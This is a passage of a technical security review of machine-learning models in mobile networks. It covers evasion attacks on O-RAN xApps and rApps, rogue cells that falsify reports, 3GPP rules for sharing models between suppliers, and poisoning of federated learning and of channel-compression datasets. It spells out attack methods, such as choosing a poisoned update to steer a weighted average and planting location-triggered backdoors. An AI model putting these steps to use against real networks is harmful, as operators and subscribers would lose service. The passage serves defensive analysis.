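Small changes to the inputs add up, so a model with many inputs can be easier to mislead. With 60 inputs, weights of the same average size and the same score of 0.6, changing each input by 0.003 would be enough. Real scores tend to grow with the number of inputs, which makes the attacker's advantage smaller than in this example. Still, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* that their attacks did more damage to a model that reads 16,384-pixel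 images than to one that reads 60 numbers, and they attribute the difference to the number of inputs.

### Phones and base stations that misreport

The easiest way for an attacker to feed false measurements to a model is through a phone, which requires only a subscription and control over what the phone sends. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) treats phones as untrusted and considers how they could interfere with traffic steering, the task of deciding which cell serves which phone. By manipulating its signals, a phone could get better service than it is entitled to, or stop the network from steering legitimate users. The paper rates the impact as medium. One phone reports only on itself, so it has little effect on a model that uses averages over a whole cell. *FRAME* (2025), a method for rating such risks, therefore also considers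 botnets, which are groups of hijacked phones under one attacker's control. Mayhoub and colleagues also list botnets as a threat to the models on both controllers.

A base station reports on a whole cell. To falsify its reports, an attacker must own the cell, break into it or compromise one of its suppliers. Ownership is plausible because operators increasingly share networks. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of indoor cells in the United Kingdom that serve four operators at once. The paper also describes a financial motive. Other operators pay a cell's owner when their customers' phones use it, so a cell that attracts more phones earns more money.

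Aizikovich and colleagues ran their experiment on the traffic-steering applications (xApps) of the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project. One xApp flags phones with unusual service quality, another forecasts the quality each phone would get from neighbouring cells, and a third decides whether to move the phone. The attacker controls one cell and knows which steering method the network uses. The researchers trained a substitute for the forecasting model and used it to find altered reports that would raise the forecast for the attacker's cell to a better category, on a scale of poor, average, good and excellent. The cell then sent those reports to the controller.

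In a simulated area with six cells and 50 moving phones, the malicious cell served an average of 10.61 phones when it reported false measurements, up from 4.27 when it reported accurate ones. The paper describes this as "248.5% greater", but 10.61 is 248.5 per cent of 4.27, so the increase is 148.5 per cent. A neighbouring cell dropped from 14.34 phones to 8.21. When two cells reported false measurements at once, the same neighbour fell to 7.23.

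Aizikovich and colleagues do not report how far the altered measurements were from the true ones, and they did not test a cell that simply overstates all its performance measurements. It is unclear, then, how much of the gain came from weaknesses in the model and how much from false reporting alone, which would mislead any forecasting model that does not check its inputs. They proposed a detector for false reports in the running network, but did not try to make the forecasting model more robust.

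### The E2 interface and the shared data layer

An attacker on the E2 interface can alter the reports from every base station that uses the link, but must be inside the operator's transport network, and the link's IPsec protection must be missing or broken.

The controller's internal connections may be weaker than the interface itself. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* cites Hung and colleagues' finding that the E2 manager, which manages the connected base-station units, used unencrypted HTTP. A malicious xApp could read and change messages there. The same analysis describes a redirect attack on the routing tables that tell xApps where to send data. The controller does not authenticate the sender of these tables, so an attacker could distribute a false one and divert data through a fake xApp. The non-real-time controller can also take in data from outside the network,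 so a compromised data provider could supply false values to rApps.

To write to the shared data layer, an attacker needs an onboarded application with write permission, which an operator may grant too broadly. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* cites a study by the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own security group that found the controller's databases lacked authentication or authorisation. Stricter permissions would remove many opportunities but not all. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* gives the example of an rApp that cleans and combines measurements, and so must be able to write data that other applications rely on.

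A false entry can also be altered text. Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, targeted xApps that look for attacks in the signalling messages between phones and the network. In five of 1,016 messages, they replaced letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "e" for a Latin one. All ten versions of the detector crashed at the first altered message. The researchers then tried a general-purpose language model, which processed every message but detected attacks poorly. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms in which 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.087 and 0.319. The names of signalling messages come from a published standard, so checking them against the list of valid names would probably have helped more than either model.

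### A malicious xApp that knows its target

Chiejina and colleagues ran the first system-level test of evasion attacks on xApps over a real radio link. They attacked an xApp that detects jamming. When the xApp detects interference, the base station adapts its transmission settings to keep errors low; otherwise, it uses the fastest setting it can. One version took spectrograms, which are images of signal strength by time and frequency, as input. The other used signal quality, data rate, error rate and transmission setting over 15 time windows.

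The attacker was a second xApp on the same controller, with write access to the shared database and complete knowledge of the victim's model. It altered the stored data so that a jammed signal would look clean. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98 to 0 per cent for the spectrogram model and from 97.9 to 3.7 per cent for the other. The base station kept its fast setting despite the jammer, so more blocks of data arrived damaged and throughput dropped.

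A person could have spotted the altered spectrograms even at ε = 0.03, but nobody looks at them in a control loop that finishes in about half a second. The attack relied on very favourable conditions, though. The attacker needed a jammer as well as an xApp, because disabling a jamming detector does no harm until someone jams the network. The attacker also had access to every weight in the model, which an xApp from a rival supplier normally would not have.

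*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, also from 2024, shows how an attacker might get that knowledge. Its target is a traffic-steering system of one rApp and five xApps. A malicious xApp with access to the shared data layer could collect the steering model's inputs and compare them with the resulting decisions. It could also change some entries and watch how the decisions respond. With enough pairs of inputs and decisions, the attacker can train a copy of the model and prepare attacks on it.

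### Attacks worked out on a copy

The linear classifier shows why an imperfect copy can be good enough for an attack. Suppose the attacker's copy has weights of 2 and 5 where the real model has 3 and 4. If the attacker follows the copy's shortest path to a changed decision, the direction is slightly wrong for the real model, but the change needed to mislead it grows only from 0.12 to 0.124. FGSM works equally well with the copy, because each weight has the same sign in both models and so each input is pushed the same way.

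Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues tested this in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. They attacked the same kind of jamming detector, but without access to the model itself. Their malicious xApp recorded the detector's inputs and decisions, trained several copies with different architectures, and used those copies to compute its changes to the inputs.

Speed was a problem. Computing a change for a single spectrogram took 1.4 seconds on a copy built with the MobileNet architecture and 4 seconds with DenseNet. In that time, 64.5 and 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms respectively would pass unaltered. Gajjar and colleagues therefore computed a universal perturbation in advance, a single change u that they could add to any input:

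‖u‖ ≤ ε and f(x + u) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − ζ of inputs x

Here ζ is the share of failures that the attacker will accept. The table gives the victim's accuracy under both kinds of attack. A tailored perturbation is computed for a single spectrogram. The limits on ε differ because universal perturbations use less of the size allowed. Tailored perturbations averaged about 0.19 in size, and universal ones about 0.15.

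| Architecture of the copy | Share of the victim's decisions reproduced | Victim's accuracy, tailored change (ε = 0.2) | Victim's accuracy, universal change (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim | 98.9% | 5.8% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 66.2% | 37.3% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 50.3% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 72.0% |

A copy that agrees with the victim model more often can still produce a weaker attack. ResNet reproduced almost 99 per cent of the victim's decisions, yet its universal perturbation did less damage than those of MobileNet and the single-layer model. Two models can agree on nearly all normal inputs and still respond differently to unusual ones, so an attacker has reason to try several architectures. An operator can't judge the risk from how well a copy imitates its model.

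For the live test, the researchers used MobileNet, which is faster than DenseNet. The universal perturbation made the xApp miss the jammer, which lowered throughput and raised the error rate. The tailored attack was so slow that the xApp was still correct part of the time.

The second victim was a power-saving rApp, which turns extra cells on and off as demand changes. Its model takes as input how much of each cell's capacity is in use and chooses among six actions. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked it with 40 days of data from a real city network, this time aiming for a specific wrong action. With a MobileNet copy and ε = 0.5, a universal perturbation produced that action in 68.8 per cent of attempts and some wrong action in 90 per cent. At ε = 0.1, it produced the chosen action in only 14.6 per cent. On inputs scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 lets the attacker shift a reading by half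 its range, a change that a check for implausible jumps might well have caught.

Even at the rApp's slower pace, tailored changes were impractical on a large scale. One iterative method took almost 30 minutes to prepare 500, while the universal perturbation was ready at once. In an emulated network, the attack switched off two of six extra cells at peak time. Their users moved to the cell that provides basic coverage, which could not carry the load, and throughput dropped suddenly.

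### One model, many customers

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, presented in July 2026, describes an attacker who has no access to the model's architecture, gradients or training data and cannot query it. Most attackers face the same limits when an operator builds a model for its own use. But a supplier that sells one xApp to many operators may also sell it to an attacker who poses as a customer or works for one. Even if the copy is a sealed binary, the attacker can send it as many inputs as they like and record the outputs, with no risk that the target will notice.

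Having a purchased copy of the model may make the attack only modestly stronger. Gajjar and colleagues found that their black-box attack needed an ε only 0.09 larger than an attack with full knowledge of the model. The copy helps more with preparation, because the attacker no longer needs an application inside the target's network to watch the victim's decisions. The attacker can compute the universal perturbation on its own machines and needs access only to deliver it, perhaps through a different route at each operator. Open-source models carry the same risk, and anyone can download the steering applications that Aizikovich and colleagues attacked.

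None of these experiments transferred an attack from one operator's network to another's. In the jamming tests, the copy learned from the victim's own inputs and decisions. Another operator's telemetry will look different, and a supplier may retrain the model for each customer, which would weaken the attack to some degree. But if two operators run identical weights, only the data differ, and a universal perturbation is meant to work on many different inputs. It is reasonable to expect an attack to spread from one customer to the next, but nobody has measured how well it would.

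A shared model also has an advantage. If the supplier finds and fixes a weakness, every customer can have the fix in the next release, whereas a hundred operators with their own models would each have to find the weakness themselves.

### Adversarial training and distillation

Two remedies change the model itself. Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. In its ideal form, it chooses the weights θ that minimise

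the average over training examples of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the model's error when the right answer is y. The model thus learns from the worst change that an attacker could make within the limit. In practice, developers approximate this worst case with attacks such as FGSM.

Defensive distillation trains two models of the same size. The first, the teacher, turns its raw scores z into probabilities with a temperature T:

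P(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

For two classes with scores of 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent, while a temperature of 20 gives 55 and 45. The second model, the student, learns from these softer probabilities as well as the true labels, and is then used in the xApp. Its output changes more smoothly, so an attacker has weaker gradients to follow.

Chiejina and colleagues found that distillation worked much better than adversarial training. Under attack at ε = 0.1, the distilled models were still 96 per cent accurate on spectrograms and 98.3 per cent accurate on network measurements. Adversarial training hardly helped the spectrogram model and only somewhat helped the network-measurement model. But the researchers had used changes of only one size in that training, ε = 0.02, a fifth of the largest change in the test.

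Gajjar and colleagues found the opposite, that training on altered examples protected the model more than distillation did. They altered 1,500 training examples at seven sizes, from 0.02 to 0.5, which enlarged the training set eightfold to 12,000. The attacker's average change had to be 0.16 larger to mislead this model than to mislead the undefended one. Distillation raised it by only 0.05, probably because hiding the model's gradients matters little when the attacker can use the gradients of a copy. The two studies share an author, Vijay Shah, and the later one is the better guide because its attacker knows less and still misleads the model.

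Even the adversarially trained detector failed once the average change reached 0.35. The result may also overstate the protection, because the researchers generated the training examples with the same DenseNet copy that the attacker used. A supplier could not count on guessing which model an attacker would use. For the power-saving rApp, adversarial training again gave better protection overall, though distillation did better against small changes. Neither method adds any delay once the model is running, but both require extra training by the supplier.

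These results concern classifiers. Gajjar and colleagues leave controllers trained by reinforcement learning to future work, but there is some evidence from related systems. Aizikovich and colleagues cite an attack on an xApp that manages phones' connections. The attack cut coverage by as much as 50 per cent, and they report that adversarial training made the model more robust.

An operator that receives a frozen binary can't apply either remedy and depends on the supplier to do so for each new version of the model. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) criticises this line of work for relying mainly on retraining or offline checks and not verifying telemetry as it arrives. Adversarial training could teach the linear classifier to ignore a drop of 0.08 in each reading, but not to detect an attacker who reports q = 0.2 and e = 0.2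 for the congested cell. The model should refuse the extra capacity when it receives those readings, because in another cell they would be true.

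## Models passed between suppliers in the core network

The core network also runs models, and its standards let one supplier's software run a model that another supplier trained. 3GPP, the partnership of regional standards bodies that specifies 5G, has written detailed rules on who may fetch a model and how suppliers should protect the file, but the rules do not cover how the model behaves once it is running.

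### The two halves of the NWDAF

3GPP's *5 Network Data Analytics Functional Description* defines two separate parts of the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). The training function trains models and distributes them. The analytics function runs them and gives other core functions predictions or statistics about the past. One NWDAF can contain either part or both, and an operator can have several NWDAFs, so a network can combine one supplier's training function with another's analytics function.

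The NWDAF interface specification from the European standards institute ETSI (2025) lists the core functions that use the NWDAF's results. The access and mobility management function, which registers phones and follows their movements, can use load predictions to choose the session management function that will set up a phone's data connection. The session management function can use them to choose the user plane function that will carry the traffic. Both management functions can change a device's mobility settings when the NWDAF reports abnormal behaviour. The policy control function can take the results into account when it assigns network resources or steers traffic.

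3GPP leaves each function to decide how to use the results, so the same faulty model can do a lot of harm in one network and little in another. Suppose two session management functions are running at 90 and 40 per cent of capacity, and a backdoored model predicts a load of 20 per cent for the busier one whenever the trigger is present. If the access and mobility function relies on the prediction alone, it will send new connections to the busier function until that function starts rejecting them. An access and mobility function that also checks the current load can avoid this mistake.

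A faulty model for detecting abnormal devices can also do indirect harm by distorting the data used to train later models. Under the same specification, the NWDAF may delete data that came from abnormal devices and train a new model without it. This gives some protection against data poisoning by devices such as the factory's machines, but it depends on the detector. If somebody has trained the detector to overlook those machines, the machines' false reports stay in the training data. If the detector instead flags devices that report accurately, the NWDAF may train the next model without their data.

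### From request to running model

Suppose supplier A makes the training function, supplier B makes the analytics function, and B's software needs a model that predicts load in one city. 3GPP's *6.2A Procedure for ML Model Provisioning* describes the request for the model, and 3GPP's *Skeleton for Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G*, a draft from May 2023, adds the security steps.

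Both functions first register with the network repository function, a directory of the core's functions that also issues access tokens. A's training function registers the kinds of prediction its models make and a list of vendors that may fetch those models. B's analytics function registers its vendor's identity. When B's function requests a token, the directory checks that B is on A's list for that kind of prediction.

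B's function then sends its request with the token. The request can specify a slice, an area, a period, a group of devices and a level of accuracy. A's function may already have a suitable model, or it may train one further. For further training, it can collect data from other core functions, the operator's management system and applications on phones, so false measurements from a phone can reach the training data here as well.

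A's function replies with the address of the model file and can include the period and area for which the model is valid. If the function later retrains the model, it sends a new notification. The operator can then receive new weights without having chosen a new product, as with xApp updates.

If the file is in the analytics data repository function, a shared store in the core, A's function adds B's function to the list of functions allowed to read the model. B's function obtains a second token, and the repository checks the token and the list. B's function then downloads and decrypts the file, which is the last step of the procedure in the draft. An operator may test the model before using it, but none of these steps requires that.

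The procedure also starts too late to cover some third-party models. According to a note in 3GPP's functional description, storing pre-trained models and delivering them to the NWDAF are outside 3GPP's scope. If a software company trains a model in its own data centre and supplier A loads it into the training function, the standard doesn't cover that first handover, and supplier B would see only that the model came from A.

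### What the releases allow between suppliers

3GPP's specifications appear to contradict each other on whether suppliers may exchange models. *4.5 Nnwdaf_MLModelProvision Service*, from an early Release 18 text of the interface specification TS 29.520, limits provisioning to "a single vendor environment". The text probably dates from 2022, since the accompanying *A.5 Nnwdaf_MLModelProvision API* is dated that year. But the early Release 18 text of the architecture specification, TS 23.288, already allows a request to include vendor-specific interoperability information, such as the model's file format and the software environment it should run in.

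This is probably because 3GPP specifies the architecture first and the exact messages later. In 2023, 3GPP's *Update to support extended parameters for ML model sharing* proposed adding the missing parameters to the interface and warned that the two specifications would otherwise not match. The same happened with the repository. 3GPP's *10 ADRF Services*, from early in Release 18, notes that the release does not specify storage of models there. In May 2023, Ericsson and Nokia proposed in 3GPP's *Update to Nnwdaf_MLModelProvision API for Supporting ML Model Retrieval with ADRF* that the interface should support fetching models from the repository.

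| Text | Date | Exchange of models between suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| TS 29.520, early Release 18 (messages) | Probably 2022 | Limited to a single vendor |
| TS 23.288, early Release 18 (architecture) | Undated | Possible if vendors agree on formats; the training function lists the vendors it allows |
| TR 33.738, Release 18 (security study) | September 2023 | Recommends access checks and encryption for sharing between vendors |
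| TS 29.520, version 19.3.0, as reproduced in a change request | August 2025 | No single-vendor note; requests can carry interoperability information |

The change request in the last row is 3GPP's *VFL Training on MLModelProvision* (2025). Its summary of changes does not mention the single-vendor limit, so an earlier version had probably already removed it. In July 2026 ETSI published version 19.7.0 of the repository's interface specification, *Analytics Data Repository Services* (2026). As of 2026, the Release 19 interface allows models from other suppliers, and an operator who finds the single-vendor note is probably reading an old version.

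The standard permits suppliers to share models, but 3GPP leaves the content and encoding of the interoperability information to the vendors, so B's software can run A's model only if the two companies have agreed on a format. A core function is therefore unlikely to load a model from a supplier with which its vendor has no agreement. However, much of the exchange depends on private agreements, which an operator cannot check against a public specification. The specifications do not show how many operators, if any, use models across suppliers in this way.

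### Who may fetch a model, and who checks it

The core's general security rules already cover the connection. 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System*, TS 33.501, requires every core function to support TLS, a standard protocol for encrypted connections, with both sides proving their identity. Its Annex X applies these protections to the NWDAF's data. An outsider therefore cannot simply connect to the core and offer a model, or change one in transit between functions.

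3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023), TR 33.738, found tokens insufficient for protecting stored models. They applied to a whole service, so the repository could not check whether a function with a valid token was entitled to a particular model. The study also warned that operators cannot fully trust the repository, because a compromised one could leak proprietary algorithms and sensitive data.

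Its conclusions add a check at each point. The directory issues a token for a specific kind of prediction, the training function approves each model a recipient requests, and the repository enforces that decision. The supplier must also encrypt a stored model unless the training function and the repository belong to the same system, vendor and operator security domain. The May 2023 draft of Annex X turns these conclusions into the procedure that supplier B followed above. A later 3GPP study cites that part of the annex by number and title, so 3GPP evidently adopted it in some form.

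These controls mainly protect the supplier's property. The directory checks the list of permitted vendors to see which companies may receive A's models, but B has no corresponding list of companies whose models it considers safe. The operator can do something similar by configuring B's function with the identities of particular training functions. But if A's training server has an intruder, or A is dishonest, the poisoned model will still come from the expected sender, with a valid token and the correct encryption.

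Encryption may not reveal that a file has changed, because some methods only hide the contents. One proposal in the study used a separate key to check integrity, but the conclusions mention only encryption. 3GPP's draft leaves the method to each vendor and does not specify how vendors exchange keys. TLS protects the file during download, so it does not help if somebody has already altered the model inside the repository. A supplier's signature on the model would reveal the change.

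None of the controls in the study's conclusions or the draft annex examines the model's behaviour. They do not require anyone to run the model on test data, compare it with an earlier version or disclose how the supplier trained it.

3GPP's study did consider the more general problem of a trusted function that misbehaves. It observed that an authenticated core function can no longer be trusted once its internal data is corrupt, and proposed that the NWDAF should watch for such functions. The signs it listed were failed access attempts, unusually high use of resources and floods of messages. A model that gives wrong predictions but issues them at the normal rate would produce none of these signs. 3GPP decided not to standardise this kind of detection in Release 18, nor a related proposal for detecting cyberattacks. According to its evaluation, the attack-detection proposal came with no evidence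 on precision or false alarms, which could lead an administrator to take the wrong action.

Accuracy monitoring comes closer to a behavioural check, although it is part of the ordinary interface. According to ETSI, a function that receives predictions can request accuracy information about them, and the NWDAF can signal it to pause its use of them. 3GPP's 2025 change request also mentions a procedure for the training function to monitor a model's accuracy. Both could expose a model that is often wrong, including a clumsily poisoned one, but they would probably miss a backdoor that is active for only a few seconds. In the example of suppliers A and B, A's own training function would do some of the monitoring, which is little help if A is the attacker.

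A more recent draft study by 3GPP (2026) on its AI enablement service has the same emphasis. It has conclusions on two issues, the authorisation of participants and secure access to models.

### How federated learning combines updates

In federated learning, several parties train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to the participants, and each trains it on its own data and sends back the changes to the weights. The server combines these changes and starts the next round. In the 5G core, one NWDAF training function can be the server and others the participants, for instance when each holds data from a different region. 3GPP calls this horizontal federated learning when the participants have the same types of measurement for different devices.

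The usual way to combine the changes is a weighted average. For a single weight w in the model:

w(new) = w + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

Here Δ_k is the change that participant k sends, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all participants. A participant with twice as much data has twice as much influence.

Suppose five honest participants with equal amounts of data send changes of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The average is 0.10. If an attacker takes over the first participant and sends 5.00 instead of 0.08, the average becomes (5.00 + 0.09 + 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12) / 5 ≈ 1.08, more than ten times the honest result. The median, the middle value when the five are in order, only moves from 0.10 to 0.11.

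| Changes the server receives | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 (all honest) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5.00, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 (one attacker) | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| 5.00, 5.00, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 (two attackers) | 2.07 | 0.12 |
| 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 0.11, 0.12 (three attackers) | 3.05 | 5.00 |
| 0.60, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 (honest but unusual) | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Averaging lets an attacker choose the result if they can guess the other changes. The four honest values add up to 0.42, so an attacker who wants an average of −0.50 sends 5 × (−0.50) − 0.42 = −2.92. By doing this for every weight, the attacker can replace the shared model with a backdoored one prepared in advance.

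The attacker doesn't need an oversized change if participants report their own numbers of examples. Suppose the four honest participants have 10,000 examples each and the attacker claims 960,000. The attacker has 96 per cent of the weight, so a change of 0.50 produces an average of about 0.48. An unweighted median doesn't use the reported numbers.

The median fails once attackers are in the majority, as the fourth row shows, and with only two participants it is the same as the average. An operator with two or three NWDAFs in a federation would therefore get little or no protection from it. If one company makes three of the five training functions, a single poisoned software update could give attackers the majority.

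The last row has no attacker. One NWDAF might serve a stadium, where traffic is very different from traffic elsewhere, and send a genuine change of 0.60. Taking the median discards that value, so the shared model will probably predict the stadium's load badly. A server cannot distinguish an attacker from an unusual location using the numbers alone.

Other methods fall between these two. The server can drop the highest and lowest values and average the rest, which gives 0.11 in the second row. It can also cap the size of each change before averaging. With a cap of 0.20, the attacker's 5.00 counts as 0.20 and the average is 0.12.

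These methods work best against large changes, but a patient attacker can send small ones. If the first participant sends 0.12 instead of 0.08, its value is within the honest range, but the average and the median both move by about 0.01. The attacker can repeat this in every round and for thousands of weights. Whether that is enough to plant a backdoor depends on the model and on how strongly the honest participants' training counteracts the changes.

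### Federated training in the 5G core

3GPP's security rules for federated learning cover who can join the group. In 3GPP's draft annex, each participant registers the vendors whose servers it accepts. To include a participant, a server requests a token from the directory, which checks the server's vendor against the participant's list. The participant needs no separate authorisation, because it can join only if the server selects it.

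3GPP's study gives reasons for protecting both sides. An unauthorised server could use up a participant's computing resources, train on its sensitive data or work out details of that data from the changes it sends. An unauthorised participant could obtain the shared model or affect it "negatively". This last threat is the closest the study's list comes to poisoning, and it covers only participants who should not have been in the group. The attacker in the example with five participants was a legitimate member whose system somebody had taken over, so it would have passed every check.

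The study's conclusions do not recommend a median, a cap or any other limit on what an authorised participant sends. Privacy is one obstacle, because the server must see each participant's changes to take a median, and according to the study those changes could reveal training data. A scheme that lets the server see only the sum would protect the data better, but it would also hide an oversized change.

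The 3GPP texts also contain no experiments with poisoned training, so they do not show how much damage one participant could do to a working NWDAF. The MalO-RAN experiments are a poor substitute because that attacker controlled the whole training process, whereas a federated participant controls only its own data and the changes it sends. The arithmetic proves that plain averaging is unsafe when participants can send changes of any size, but it does not show how well a realistic attack would survive many rounds of honest training, or how often the resulting predictions would lead a core function to a harmful decision.

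### Application providers as training partners

Release 19 extends training to participants outside the core. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of Core Network Enhanced Support for AIML* (2024), TR 33.784, considers training between NWDAFs and application functions, the software through which an application such as a video service interacts with the network. An application function may belong to an outside company.

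The method is vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different information about the same devices. For instance, the operator knows a phone's signal quality and the load on its cell, while the video company knows when playback stalled. Together they could train a model that predicts stalls. They first identify the devices that appear in both datasets. During training they keep their raw data to themselves and exchange intermediate results, such as errors and gradients, which show how the model's output should change. After training, each participant has its own local model, and the global model on the server produces the final output. Either the NWDAF or the application function can be the server.

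A late-2024 draft of the study calls for authorising the participants, protecting device identities while the datasets are matched, and protecting the training messages against reading, alteration and replay. It warns that an unauthorised participant or server could harm the model, and that altered messages could make it less accurate. But the video company would be an authorised participant, and without altering anyone's messages it could report stalls that never happened whenever its customers had less than a certain amount of capacity. The finished model would then predict poor service for them, and a policy function that relied on the prediction might give them capacity that other users need.

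Taking a median would not help here because the operator and the video company send different kinds of information, so there are no matching values to compare. The operator could compare the reported stalls with its own throughput measurements, but the video company's servers or the phone can also cause stalls, so a mismatch would be weak evidence that the reports are false.

The finished model is also difficult to test. Under 3GPP's 2025 change request, an analytics function that requests a model may receive a response that no model is available from the NWDAF because the prediction comes from vertical federated learning. It may receive the server's identity instead. If that server belongs to the video company, the operator holds only its own local part of the model and would need the company's cooperation to test the whole model.

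## Models in the radio link and in satellite networks

The radio link may soon depend on a model split between the phone and the base station. The operator usually buys neither the phone nor its software, so the phone's half of the model can come from a company with which the operator has no contract. Models in the radio link also take radio signals as input, which anyone with a transmitter can produce.

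### Beams, positions and channel reports

A base station with many antennas can concentrate its signal into a beam toward one phone by adjusting the strength and phase of what each antenna sends. To do this well, it needs channel state information (CSI), which describes how the signal from each antenna reaches the phone. Collecting CSI uses capacity that could carry data, and learned models can reduce this overhead. A beam-management model predicts the best beam after the phone has measured only a few. CSI compression shrinks the report the phone sends, and CSI prediction estimates what the channel will be by the time the base station uses that report. A positioning model estimates the phone's location from radio measurements.

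Sarikaya and Schott (2025) explain in *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* that these models can run in different places. A beam model can run in the phone or the base station, and a positioning model can run in the phone or the core network's location function. CSI prediction usually runs in the phone, using a model the vendor trained.

In Release 19, 3GPP specified signalling for beam management, positioning and CSI prediction. It kept CSI compression under study because vendors would have to cooperate in training and the gains had to justify the complexity, according to *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025). The Release 20 work on compression began in June 2025 and should continue through 2027 (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, 2025). CSI compression does not yet have a finished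 standard.

### How a pair of models compresses a report

In many networks the uplink and the downlink use different frequencies, so the base station cannot work out the downlink channel from the signals it receives, and the phone has to report it. The base station sends known reference signals, or pilots, and the phone uses them to estimate the channel and calculate the best antenna settings, called the precoder. A neural network in the phone, called the encoder, turns the precoder into a short list of numbers, which the phone rounds to a few bits each and transmits. The decoder in the base station reconstructs the precoder, and the base station uses the result to aim its signal.

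Korpi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning*, tested this over the air with a Qualcomm phone and a Nokia base station with eight antennas. Each block of the phone's channel report describes one data stream across the eight antennas and 14 parts of the frequency band. Each value has a real and an imaginary component of 16 bits, so a block takes 8 × 14 × 2 × 16 = 3,584 bits. The encoder reduces it to 64 numbers of 2 bits, or 128 bits, a 28-fold reduction. The phone sends a full report of 20 blocks every 10 milliseconds, so compression lowers its feedback traffic from about 7.2 to 0.26 megabits per second.

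Engineers judge the pair by the squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS):

SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²)

Here w is the precoder that the phone calculated and w̃ is the one that the decoder reconstructed. The term w̃ᴴw multiplies each entry of w by the complex conjugate of the matching entry of w̃ and adds the results. With two antennas and w = (1, 1), a reconstruction of (1, 0.5) scores 1.5² / (1.25 × 2) = 0.9, and a reconstruction of (1, −1) scores 0. For a phone with one antenna, the score is the share of the best possible signal power that the phone receives. A score of 0 means that it receives nothing, because the signals from the two antennas cancel.

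The better of two versions of Qualcomm's own encoder and decoder averaged 0.823, with 0.977 for the strongest stream and 0.683 for the weakest. Nokia then trained a decoder without seeing Qualcomm's models and reached 0.820. At ten outdoor locations, the phone's throughput was roughly 30 to 100 per cent higher than with an older form of report. Korpi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour the new method somewhat, because the older report used one precoder for the whole band.

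In operation, neither side can calculate the score alone, because the phone has w but no decoder and the base station has w̃ but not w. Huang and colleagues note that a copy of the decoder in the phone would solve this but make the phone much more complex. The alternative is to send extra measurements for checking, which uses some of the capacity that compression saved. In 2026, 3GPP was still discussing how to monitor compression.

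A single alarm threshold would not work well either, because normal scores differ between streams and report sizes. In results that the phone maker Vivo submitted for 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026), they ranged from 0.45 for the fourth stream in a small report to 0.92 for the first stream in a large one. The score can also rise when the wrong model is running. Huang and colleagues simulated a phone moving to an area with simpler radio conditions. The old model's SGCS sometimes improved, although a better-suited model would have scored about 10 per cent higher.

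### What the companies exchange

The Release 18 study described three ways to train a pair. Under Type 1, one side trains both halves and hands one over. Under Type 2, both sides train together and exchange intermediate results, such as gradients. Under Type 3, each side trains its own half separately. Most research still uses Type 1, according to *Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (2026). Type 1 is also the easiest for a dishonest supplier to exploit, because the supplier can put a backdoor directly into the half that the other company will run.

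Nokia's *Network-first Separate Training with Raw Dataset Sharing* (2023) objects that joint training forces companies to disclose proprietary models and exposes the system to adversarial attacks. 3GPP's Release 19 studies concentrated on Type 3 and its variants. But separate training still requires the companies to share something, or the decoder could not interpret the encoder's messages. 3GPP's *FL summary # 1 for inter-vendor training collaboration* (2025) lists three options for Release 20:

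| Option | What the companies share | What the recipient takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified reference model | A model defined in the standard, against which each company trains its own half | That the reference model works well on channels its developers did not test |
| Standard encoder structure with exchanged parameters | The network side's encoder weights, without the channel data behind them | That the encoder's messages are right, since the phone company does not receive the decoder |
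| Standard dataset | Examples of channels with the matching compressed messages | That the examples are honest and cover the conditions phones will meet |

Poisoning the dataset would be simple in principle. In the two-antenna example, an attacker could take some channels whose best precoder is (1, 1) and pair them with the message for (1, −1). An encoder trained on those examples would learn to send the wrong message for such channels, and the base station would then send the phone a signal that cancels itself out. If only channels with an unusual feature were paired with the wrong message, the encoder would have a backdoor. The feature could come from a particular place, so that taking the phone there would trigger the backdoor.

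A network vendor has little reason to poison the dataset it sends to a phone company, because it already controls the decoder and the beam. An intruder who can alter the dataset before the phone company receives it has more to gain. The motives also change when the phone company trains first, as Qualcomm did in the test with Nokia. Korpi and colleagues showed that Nokia could train one decoder on datasets for two different encoders, and that this lowered the average score by at most about 0.01 compared with separate decoders. If rival phone makers supplied those datasets, a poisoned one might damage the shared decoder's service to a competitor's phones. The decoder receives an index for each encoder, which may limit the damage, but the experiment did not include a dishonest participant.

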